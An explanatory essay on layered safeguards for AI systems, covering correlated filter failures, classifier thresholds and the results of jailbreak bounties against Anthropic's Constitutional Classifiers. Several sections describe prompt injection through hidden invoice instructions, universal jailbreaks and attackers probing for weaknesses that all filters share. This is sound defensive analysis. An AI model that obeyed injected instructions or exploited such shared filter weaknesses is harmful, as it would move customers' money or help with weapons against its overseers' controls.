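# Layered safeguards in AI systems: when controls at one level can make up for risks left at another

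## What are the layers of an AI system, and what would it mean for one to make up for another?

Engineers can reduce the risks of an AI product such as a chatbot at several levels: the data used to train the model, the model itself, the filters that check what goes in and comes out, the application that connects the model to other software, the rules about who may use it, and the people who watch it in use. Each level is a *layer*, and a *safeguard* is any measure at any layer that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Lower layers are closer to the training data and to the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine the model's answers. Higher layers are closer to the use of the product. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains after all the safeguards have acted.

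No safeguard for AI works every time, so developers use several, hoping that the failure of one won't by itself lead to harm. This approach is called *defence in depth*. Developers may then be tempted to leave a flawed model unfixed because they expect a filter to catch its bad answers.

### A bank's assistant, from the bottom up

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a bank puts an assistant in its phone app, and customers use it to ask about charges, freeze a lost card or move money. The bank rents the model from the developer that trained it and sends each customer's message to it over the internet.

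The bottom layer is the training data, which only the developer controls. The people who work on it see enormous numbers of documents but not the customers who will later use the app. They can change what the model knows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts produced for governments, judges that removing data works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. A developer might therefore remove much of virology, but it could hardly remove a model's tendency to be talked into a bad transfer, because no specific set of documents corresponds to that behaviour.

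The next layer is training the model's behaviour. Developers have people rate the model's answers and adjust the weights towards the answers that score well. They also write attacks and train the model to refuse them. The trainers see sample conversations, and the main advantage of working at this layer is that a change reaches every product that runs on the new version of the model. But training makes good behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. The failure that should worry the bank most is *prompt injection*, in which the assistant reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the customer had given them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an earlier instalment of the same series, puts attackers' success rate at about half when they have ten attempts. That figure is based on developers' own reports for major models released up to mid-2025,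 and it covers prompt injection in a slightly wider sense, meaning inputs designed to get round safeguards.

Filters sit around the model. A filter is usually a *classifier*, meaning a separate model, or a detector reading the main model's internal activity, that flags harmful requests or answers. The developer and the bank can each run their own. An ordinary classifier works only from the text of the request, the answer and perhaps the whole conversation. It can block an answer or pass the conversation to a member of staff, but it doesn't change what the model knows. It also makes mistakes in both directions, missing some harmful text and flagging some that is harmless. A customer who has just lost money to a scam might ask how it works so that she can warn her father, and her request would look a lot like one from someone planning a scam. Blocking her would be a *false positive*, and a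 bank that gets many complaints of this kind will be under pressure to loosen the filter.

The application belongs to the bank, whose engineers decide which tools the assistant gets and what each one can do. Their code can use facts that the model's developer never sees, such as who has logged in, what the account holds and whether the payee is new. It can also refuse an action whatever the model outputs. If a line hidden in an invoice leads the model to request a £4,000 transfer, the payment code can reject the request because the limit is £500. Google's *Controls*, a catalogue of security measures for AI systems, recommends giving such an assistant the fewest tools and powers that the task needs, and asking for the user's approval before any action that alters their data or is taken on their behalf.

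Access rules determine who can use the assistant. They include the bank's login and the developer's terms about which companies may buy the model. Staff at this layer know identities and account histories but may never read a conversation. They can block a person or open a risky function to a small group first.

Monitoring and response come last, and both companies do some of each. They often start only after someone has been harmed. The developer may notice the same odd request arriving through forty unrelated products. The bank notices complaints, or a cluster of payments to one new account. Between them, the two companies can suspend a user, switch off the transfer tool, go back to an older model or try to recover the money.

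This divides the work awkwardly, because only the developer can alter the model and only the bank can see the customers. Google assigns each measure in its catalogue to model creators, model consumers (here, the bank) or both. It lists four specific measures against "rogue actions" by an assistant, and three of them are for consumers alone: user approval, limited permissions and logging. Every specific measure against data poisoning, which is tampering with what a model learns from, is for the creator or for a consumer that stores the model itself, which the bank does not do. The bank can still attack its own assistant as a test and watch for trouble, since Google applies those general measures to all risks. But if the model arrived with a planted flaw, the bank can only contain it.

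So a developer who relies on higher layers has usually made a choice. For the bank there was never an alternative.

### Backup, complement, substitute

When people talk of one layer making up for another, they can mean several different things.

Suppose training has taught the model to refuse to discuss other people's accounts, and the application fetches only the logged-in customer's records. Each safeguard is a *backup* for the other, because either one alone would keep a stranger's balance private.

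A *complement* covers a different harm. The bank's output filter catches insulting language, and its transfer limit stops large thefts. The bank wants both, because a better filter would not make up for a missing limit. A long list of safeguards may consist mostly of complements, in which case its length is a poor measure of protection against any one harm.

A *substitute* is a safeguard that lets someone leave another layer weak. The bank knows that the model will sometimes follow an instruction hidden in an invoice. It can't retrain the model, and customers like uploading invoices, so it accepts the weakness and has the app ask customers to confirm every payment on a separate screen, which the payment code fills in without the model. Only a substitute is an *offset* in the full sense, meaning a safeguard at one layer that reduces a risk left open at another to an acceptable level.

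Two safeguards that start as backups for each other can become substitutes, with one making up for a weakness in the other. In the example of the stranger's balance, suppose the bank has both safeguards in March but finds that the model's refusals irritate people with joint accounts. By June it has switched to a version that refuses less, on the grounds that the application checks the records anyway. A diagram of the system would still show both safeguards. But if a software update broke the record check, the bank would have had one safeguard left in March and would have roughly none in June. Using one safeguard to make up for weakening another removes a backup. That can be sensible, as long as nobody keeps counting the weakened safeguard.

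When two companies are involved, this can also happen by accident. The developer leaves a weakness for its customers to handle, and the customers assume the developer has handled it. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues list determining who is best placed to reduce each risk among the main unsolved problems for policymakers, and note that developers, hosting platforms and other firms in the chain share little information with one another.

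Offsets on a much larger scale already exist. In 2025, tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule out that new models might help someone create biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues recount in the 2025 update that the companies released the models with tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Any dangerous ability remained in the models, so the companies relied on the safeguards around them to limit the risk.

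### Fewer harms or smaller ones

A safeguard can lower the chance of a harm or limit its size, and the two are easy to confuse because they can produce the same average loss. In an invented example, the bank's assistant makes 100 transfers that it shouldn't in a million conversations, each of £5,000, and the loss is £500,000. A filter that stops nine in ten of them leaves 10 bad transfers and cuts the loss to £50,000. A limit of £500 per conversation, with no filter, leaves all 100 bad transfers but also cuts the loss to £50,000.

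The bank should care whether it uses the filter or the limit. With the filter, ten people lose £5,000 each, which may be their rent, while with the limit a hundred people lose £500 each. Attackers may also learn to word their requests so that the filter stops only half of them, which would raise the total loss to £250,000. With the limit, the loss would stay at £50,000, because the limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. This works only if the bank sets the limit per conversation, since with a limit per transfer the assistant could send £500 ten times.

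Risk engineers usually draw this as a bowtie diagram, which Bengio and colleagues include in the 2026 report among the methods for analysing AI risk. The harmful event is at the knot, with the controls that act before it on one side and those that act after it on the other. For some harms, very few controls can help after the event. For example, if the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, no limit can make the disclosure a tenth as harmful.

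### Slices of cheese

Defence in depth is usually pictured as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, set out this picture around 1990 to explain accidents. Every slice has holes that move and change size, and harm gets through when the holes line up. The idea itself is older. Armies placed one line behind another to slow and wear down an attacker whom a single front might not hold. Reactor designers adopted the phrase for a series of physical barriers between the fuel and the public, with emergency plans behind them, and computer-security engineers adopted it for networks that limit what a thief can do with a stolen password. These ideas are not quite the same, since the army's lines delay an attacker, while a reactor's containment building mostly limits an accident that has already begun. The cheese picture treats every slice as the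 same sort of thing, and it can't show the size of a harm or that someone cut one slice thinner because there was another behind it. It can also lead people to multiply the slices' failure rates together, which is correct only if one safeguard's failure does not make another's more likely.

### Layering in the International AI Safety Report

Both instalments of the *International AI Safety Report* use the Swiss cheese picture and sort safeguards by when they act. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues put training methods first, then classifiers and similar guards at deployment, then tools such as watermarks that trace AI-made content after release, and finally society's ability to resist and recover from harm. The bank's filters and transfer limits all fall under deployment in this scheme. The update also lists the points where someone can monitor a running system: the hardware, the inputs,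 the model's internal computations, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, and the outputs.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues keep the same order but also include controls unrelated to the AI system, such as those on the reagents that a biological attack would need. They expect layering to help mainly against accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse, and less against diffuse effects such as those on the labour market.

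They define defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers", so that if one fails the others still work. This definition describes backups, but the safeguards in the two documents are more varied. A watermark helps an investigator find out where a fake video came from, but it would not have stopped the model from making the video, and it is irrelevant to a bad bank transfer. The definition also requires the layers to be independent, which real safeguards may not be. The 2025 update itself cites research in which attacks designed against each layer in turn got through several layers.

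In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues call the overall effectiveness of current measures uncertain and report significant disagreement about whether they are sufficient. They attribute the uncertainty to a shortage of shared metrics and tests. They also cite an OECD study of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. The position had changed little by February 2026. Companies' safety frameworks commonly call for testing a model's abilities before safeguards are applied and analysing the risk that remains afterwards, which is the right approach for judging whether the safeguards make up for the model's risks. But Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's pre-release decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

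The bank, and everyone in its position, faces two questions. The first is whether safeguards at higher layers can offset the risks that remain at lower ones, and if so, which risks. The second is whether somebody has to evaluate and reduce the risk again at every new *deployment stage*, meaning each step at which a model meets new users, tools, data or powers, or whether an earlier result can carry over. The developer tested its model before the bank gave it a payment tool, and the 2026 report describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use.

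## How much protection do extra layers add?

Suppose a company puts two filters around a chatbot, and each misses 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the second filter will miss 10% of what gets past the first, so together they will miss 1%. A third filter of the same quality would lower the figure to 0.1%, and a fourth to 0.01%. Under this *product rule*, a few mediocre filters seem to give as much protection as one excellent filter.

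The rule holds only if the filters' mistakes are unrelated, a property called *independence*. They may not be, because some harmful requests are harder to recognise than others, and a request that is hard for one filter is probably hard for the next.

### Easy requests and hard ones

Suppose nine in ten harmful requests are easy to recognise, because the user asks openly, and one in ten is hard. Filter A misses 1% of the easy requests and 91% of the hard ones, or 10% overall (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%). The company adds Filter B, which comes from a different supplier but has the same strengths and weaknesses. Assume, generously, that A and B make their mistakes independently within each kind of request.

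Both filters will miss an easy request only 0.01% of the time, but they will both miss a hard one 83% of the time. Since hard requests are a tenth of the total, the pair misses 8.3% of all harmful requests, rather than the 1% calculated with the product rule. Adding a third filter with the same miss rates lowers this only to 7.5%, and the company would need 25 such filters in total to get below 1%.

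B adds so little because 91% of the requests that A lets through are hard. B misses 10% of the ordinary mix of requests, but 83% of those that get past A.

The correction to the product rule takes a little algebra. Write a(x) for the chance that A misses a request of kind x, and b(x) for the chance that B does. The chance that both miss is the average of a(x) × b(x) over all harmful requests. Now split each chance into the filter's overall average plus the amount by which kind x departs from that average. Multiply out, take the average, and the cross terms vanish, because departures from an average cancel out. This remains:

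joint miss rate = (A's average × B's average) + covariance of a and b

The *covariance* is the average of the two departures multiplied together. For A and B, the departures are −9 percentage points on easy requests and +81 on hard ones, so the covariance is 0.9 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.81² = 0.0729. Adding the product, 0.01, gives 0.0829, which rounds to the 8.3% above.

The difficulty argument comes from software engineering. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied systems in which several programmers separately write the same critical program and the versions vote on each answer. They proved that the versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, meaning that the same proportion of programmers would get each one wrong. Otherwise, the variance in difficulty measures the departure from independence. Because a variance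 can't be negative, separately written versions fail together at least as often as the product rule predicts, and usually more often.

Two coins illustrate this. Under one condition, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each has a 50% chance of tails, but the chance of two tails is 26% instead of 25%. Neither coin affects the other, so the extra percentage point comes entirely from the shared condition.

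A difference of one percentage point matters when failures are rare, which is when engineers most want to multiply failure rates. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions voting together cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the spread of difficulty because hardly anyone had measured it, but the example shows that very reliable components can still be far from independent.

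### A better partner for Filter A

Filters with opposite weaknesses should have a joint miss rate below the product of their individual miss rates, just as filters with shared weaknesses have one above it. Suppose the company buys Filter C instead of B. C misses 11% of easy requests but only 1% of hard ones, and its average miss rate is also 10%.

| Kind of request | Share of harmful requests | A misses | B misses | C misses | A and B both miss | A and C both miss |
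|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 91% | 1% | 83% | 0.91% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.19% |

A and C together miss 0.19%, about a fifth of what the product rule predicts, so the covariance is now negative. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. They showed that such programs could, in theory, fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, then applied the same equation to pairs of systems that detect break-ins on a computer network. These pairs closely resemble an AI company's filters, since either detector can raise the alarm.

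They conclude that a buyer shouldn't simply choose the two best detectors. Suppose a Filter D misses half as many requests of every kind as A does: 0.5% of easy ones and 45.5% of hard ones, for an average of 5%. Pairing D with A leaves a joint miss rate of 4.1%, while pairing C with A leaves 0.19%, even though C's average is worse than D's. A company that chose by average score would therefore pick the wrong filter to pair with A.

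Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to report results by type of attack, which few of the evaluations they knew of did. Testers can also use these results to calculate the highest rate at which two filters could both miss, without assuming that their mistakes are independent. For any kind of request, two filters can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone. A is better on easy requests and C on hard ones, and each misses 1% where it is better, so together they miss at most 1% overall. The same reasoning shows only that A and B together miss at most 10%.

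Someone who can test the pair directly can also divide its joint miss rate by the product of the two separate rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio of this sort for AI models that check code written by other models. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and anything above 1 means they are correlated. The ratio would be 8.3 for A and B and 0.19 for A and C.

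### The beta factor

Few companies have miss rates for every kind of request. A cruder correction, the *beta factor*, comes from work on redundant hardware. It assumes that a fixed fraction, beta, of each safeguard's failures are *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause, such as a crash of the server they all run on, defeats all the safeguards at once. It treats the remaining failures as independent.

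With a miss rate of 10% and a beta of 0.1, the shared cause makes both filters miss the same 1% of requests. Each filter misses another 9% on its own, and these misses overlap by chance on 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, of requests. The joint miss rate is therefore about 1.8%, nearly double the rate the product rule gives. A third filter lowers it to 1.07%, but adding more can't bring it below 1%, because the shared cause makes every filter fail. After the second or third layer, the company would do better to spend its money on reducing the shared cause.

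The method relies on a single number, beta, which can't describe every pair of layers well. Matching the 8.3% for A and B would take a beta of about 0.83, which nobody would guess for two products from different suppliers. No beta fits A and C, because their joint failure rate is below the 1% that a beta of zero gives. Eckhardt and Lee had similar doubts about an earlier model that used a single correlation figure, because the chance of a shared failure probably varies from input to input.

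### Twenty-seven programmers, one specification

All these miss rates are invented. Whether separately made safeguards fail in the same cases has to be tested, and the classic test comes from *N-version programming*, which means running several versions of a program side by side and taking the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, an Airbus airliner had two separately written programs controlling its flaps, and a Swedish railway switched its signals to red if its two programs disagreed. Some engineers argued that voting would let them accept less reliable versions, which uses one safeguard to justify weakness in another, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

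In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of the same program, each written separately by a student at one of two American universities. The program used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile, by checking fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

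Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson put the excess at about 100 standard deviations. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

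The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but occasionally gives the wrong answer on a computer because of rounding. More than one student missed one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Having the same teacher can't explain the shared faults, because every one found in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities. Experience didn't prevent them either, since the program by the student who knew most about this type of software contained several.

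Knight and Leveson claimed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it was useless. They had tested one problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations and asked each for one program. Twelve configurations produced no program, and nine programs crashed immediately or failed the same kind of 200-test screening, which left 48 for the million-input run.

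The programs in this collection came from several companies' models and were written in Pascal, Python and Rust, but their failures were not independent. Although 27 of the 48 programs never failed, two or more failed on 429 inputs, against about 115 expected under independence, an excess of 29 standard deviations. Changing the language or the agent helped less than one might hope. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both had some failures, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these shared failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, where many agents computed the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

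Ron and colleagues still recommend the technique because voting reduced failures. They formed all 17,296 possible trios from the 48 programs and took each trio's majority answer. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios had none.

One program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of all the failures in the collection. Without it, the average number of failures per program would be about 173, so most of the benefit of voting came from outvoting one bad program. A longer screening test would probably have caught that program too, since a program that fails 1% of the time has only about a one-in-eight chance of passing 200 tests. The trios that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419 for any trio. Voting therefore tended to remove either all the failures or almost none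 of the shared ones, depending on whether two of the three programs had the same fault.

This is limited evidence about AI safeguards. It still covers only one small problem, and Ron and colleagues list the models' overlapping training data as one possible reason the failures overlapped. The inputs were also random, whereas people who seriously test an AI system's filters look for weaknesses that all of them share.

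### What the extra layers cost

Usually any one of the safeguards around an AI system can block a request, so an extra filter can't increase the number of harmful requests that get through. It can under majority voting, which is rare. Three filters like A deciding by majority would miss 98% of the hard requests, compared with 91% for A alone, because usually at least two of the three would be wrong. The drawback of letting every filter block requests is that false positives accumulate.

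If each of three filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and each filter misses 10% of those. Even with full independence, the returns shrink quickly:

| Filter added | Further harmful requests stopped | Further harmless requests blocked |
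|---|---|---|
| First | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Second | 9 | about 9,900 |
| Third | 0.9 | about 9,800 |

The third filter blocks nearly ten thousand people with legitimate questions to stop, on average, less than one harmful request. That might be justified when the harmful request is for help with a biological weapon, but it plainly isn't when the harm is insulting language.

Overlap between filters weakens protection, but it also reduces the total number of harmless requests blocked. If each of the three filters wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, the total stays at 1% when they all block the same requests and reaches 3% when they never block the same ones. A company that picks its filters for their differences may therefore get better protection but annoy more customers. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that each added intrusion detector brings more false alarms, adds running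 costs and slows machines.

A company could instead block only when at least two of the three filters agree. If the filters made mistakes independently, false positives would fall to 0.03% and the miss rate would be 2.8%. But with three filters like A, the miss rate would be 9.8%, hardly better than one filter alone.

### Attackers who try again

A miss rate describes one attempt, and attackers can make many. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past all the layers, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To lower that chance to 1%, the company would have to cut the joint miss rate to 0.01%. By the product rule, that would take two more filters that each miss 10% of attempts.

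Bengio and colleagues' figure for prompt injection, that about half of attackers succeed within ten attempts, can be read the same way. If the attempts are independent, it corresponds to a success rate of roughly 7% per attempt, and an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% estimate can be too high or too low. If a filter always returns the same result for the same text, sending that text a hundred times works no better than sending it once. But an attacker who adjusts each request based on which earlier ones failed will do better than 63%. Littlewood and Strigini add that once somebody finds a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it. The chance of a first success is then a poor guide to how many more will follow.

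Attackers also choose the mix of requests, and every average in this section depends on that mix. Together, A and C miss 0.19% of harmful requests when one in ten is hard, so 100 independent attempts drawn from that mix have a 17% chance of at least one success. If an attacker sends only hard requests, A and C miss 0.91%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises to 60%. Against A and B, the same attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

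Limiting the number of attempts can reduce risk more than adding another filter. If the company suspends an account after ten suspicious requests, a 1% miss rate gives the account's owner about a 10% chance of success, compared with 63% over 100 requests. The owner can open another account, so the benefit depends on how well the access rules identify people.

### Many weak layers or one strong one

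Some people doubt that layering imperfect safeguards can stop a very capable attacker. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, Oscar Delaney (writing as OscarD) accepts much of the usual case for layering, including that the first improvements to any layer are usually the cheapest, that different layers stop different threats, and that even a layer that fails may slow an attacker down or raise the alarm. But he argues that an intelligent attacker can probe every layer and target its weakest point, so someone skilled enough might get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. His example is a government's hackers using software flaws that nobody else knows about against a company's consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs. He would rather have one highly secure layer in such a case. He thinks this matters for AI because the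 attacker may be a powerful state or an AI system more capable than any human.

Security engineers had met a version of this argument long before. Littlewood and Strigini say the main objection to redundancy in security is that whoever can defeat one defence can defeat two copies of it. They answer that the value of redundancy depends on what the attacker has to do, and give the example of the internet's thirteen root name servers, which help computers find addresses. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs thirteen times the effort of guessing one. An attacker who finds a back door in software that all the servers share needs hardly any more effort to break into all thirteen than to break into one. And if corrupting a single server is enough to subvert the rest, having thirteen makes the attacker's job easier than having one.

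OscarD's argument fits the earlier arithmetic if we replace "hard requests" with "capable attackers". Suppose one attacker in ten is capable, and each weak filter stops 99% of ordinary attackers but only 9% of capable ones. Five such filters let through 62% of capable attackers, even if their mistakes are otherwise independent. It would take 32 weak filters to match a single strong filter that lets through 5% of attackers of either kind. If one trick defeats every weak filter, as OscarD fears, no number of weak filters would match the strong one.

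Chris Leong, replying to the post, compared weak layers to six children standing in front of a tank. Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers don't treat layering as a choice between many bad barriers and one good one. They add barriers because even an excellent one may have holes that nobody has found, and this doesn't justify making any of them weaker. The figures partly support zeshen. Adding one weak filter to the strong one cuts the overall miss rate from 5% to 0.5%, but against capable attackers the rate falls only from 5% to 4.6%. A company could accurately report the 0.5% figure and still be almost as exposed as before to the most dangerous attackers.

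OscarD replied that budgets are limited, so there is a choice between a few stronger layers and a larger number of weaker ones. Software engineers have argued over the same choice, whether to build several versions of a program or to put one version through "heroic testing". Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, who use that term in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), note that in the known experiments diverse versions were, on average, more reliable than a single one. That doesn't show that diverse versions are the better investment, because a company could have spent the cost of the extra versions on improving the one it had.

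Improving each layer can also reduce the variety among them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike. If the company trains filters A and B on the same known attacks until neither misses any easy requests, each filter's average miss rate drops from 10% to 9.1%. The joint miss rate stays at 8.3%, because nearly all the shared failures were already on hard requests.

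On these numbers, the strong layer protects better against a capable attacker, provided that somebody can build one and show that it is strong. OscarD would far prefer one strong argument that a vastly capable AI system is safe, with every step checkable by people, to a collection of fuzzy ones. But he concedes that such arguments are hard to find, and that even an argument that puts the risk very low may contain a mistake nobody has noticed.

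## How far can filters make up for a dangerous ability in the model?

Developers have left some recent models with dangerous abilities in biology and hacking because the same knowledge helps people develop medicines and repair software. They rely largely on filters to keep those abilities from users who would misuse them. Developers have published a lot about how well the filters work, and governments have tested some of the filters.

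### One request, seven checks

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write a program that breaks into a hospital's booking server. He says the hospital hired him to test its security, which may well be true.

The developer first checks the user's account. Later filters may be looser if the user belongs to a programme for vetted security testers, or tighter if the user's past activity looks risky. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter set of refusals, which the company trained into its most capable public model and can switch on for accounts that look risky.

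An input classifier then scores his message on how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above a certain threshold, the system refuses or passes the message to a weaker model. Otherwise, the message reaches the main model, which has also been trained to decline such requests.

If the model starts to answer anyway, two more detectors run while it writes: a linear probe and an output classifier. Models produce text in fragments called *tokens*, and each token takes a huge number of calculations inside the model. A *linear probe* multiplies the results of those calculations by fixed weights and adds them up to give a running score for harm. Because the model has already done the calculations, the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on one mid-sized model,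 compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The output classifier reads the text as it appears. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built one that estimates after every token whether the finished answer will be harmful, so it can cut an answer off in mid-sentence (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

The last two checks come after the man has his answer. Staff and software search the logs for patterns that no single message reveals, and the developer can then restrict or ban the account. This can't undo what he has learned, but it can stop his next request. OpenAI relies on this to help prevent the misuse of its models for biological weapons. It reasons that an attacker would need tailored help over many steps, so it is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer.

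Only the checks on his account and his history can help to tell whether he really is a tester.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score is too high. Suppose the score is an accurate probability, p, that a request is harmful. Letting a harmful request through costs L, and blocking a harmless one costs c. Blocking is worthwhile when

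p × L > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + L)

If missing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Blocking a request at that threshold is the right decision even though 999 in 1,000 such requests are harmless. People who complain that a filter for catastrophic harms blocks mostly innocent questions are probably correct, but the filter may still be working as intended.

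Nobody knows L for a biological attack, so in practice developers start from complaints about refusals. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than half a percentage point to refusals on a public collection of long conversations. They set a looser limit of 5% on two other sets of questions.

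The formula also suggests that a developer can lower the threshold by making false positives less annoying to users. If an answer from a weaker model annoys a user a tenth as much as a refusal, giving that answer instead lowers the threshold in the example from 0.1% to 0.01%, assuming that the weaker model can't do the harm itself. Another method is a *cascade*, in which a fast filter flags messages generously and a slower, better one makes the decision. A false positive from the first filter then uses a little more computing time instead of annoying a user.

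### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues named their filters after a "constitution", a plain-English list of what a model may and may not discuss. In the section on chemical weapons, for example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes thousands of questions and answers on both permitted and forbidden topics, other programs translate and rephrase them, and the filters train on the results. To cover a new danger, the company edits the list and retrains the filters.

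The paper's main results come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that Anthropic opened to paid attackers, about 183 of whom actively took part. They tried to make it answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on it and submitted 113 reports. None got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to, but only because a bug let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. The prototype was also unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

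The second system was practical, but the attackers had never tried to break it. It covered only chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated jailbreaks, including types missing from its training. These succeeded 86% of the time against the model's refusal training alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The improved method wrongly blocked about 1.7% of traffic when it covered the attackers' wider set of weapons topics.

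Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the human attacks with different layers switched on. Against a model with no safety training, the attacks succeeded only 16% of the time, partly because many attackers had disguised their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while each classifier stopped most of those that got past the earlier layers, a much larger share than Filter B stopped behind Filter A in the earlier example.

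Testers look for *universal* jailbreaks in particular because these remove the protection that comes from a project having many steps. The best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If making a weapon took ten steps, and he had a 60% chance of getting good instructions for each, he would get all ten about 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, which also allows for partial answers, to argue that imperfect filters can cut the risk of a long project by orders of magnitude. But the calculation treats the steps as independent, and they aren't for someone with a universal jailbreak, who gets nearly all the answers at once.

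### The 2026 version

Further testing found weaknesses in the 2025 design, in which one classifier read the question and another read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier* that reads the answer together with the question. It needed 50% more compute, so they added a cascade and later made a linear probe its first stage. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then bases its decision about that traffic on a weighted average of the two scores.

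The attackers now had eight questions, and a "high-risk" jailbreak was one that got useful answers to more than five of them.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
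| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large fall in running costs matters for safety because a company is more likely to keep a cheap filter running on everything. The improvement in robustness is harder to judge. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably harder to beat than the older design, but these results aren't enough to distinguish it from the plain cascade. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new techniques account for little of that difference.

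Combining the probe with a classifier cut successful attacks substantially, while combining two text-reading classifiers brought only a modest gain. The probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with the classifier's than the two text-reading classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Littlewood and Strigini gave the same reason for pairing intrusion detectors.

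Nobody found a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of paid attacks on the final system, but this shows only what the participants could do for the money on offer. The plain cascade had also come through its bounty programme without a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme then found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

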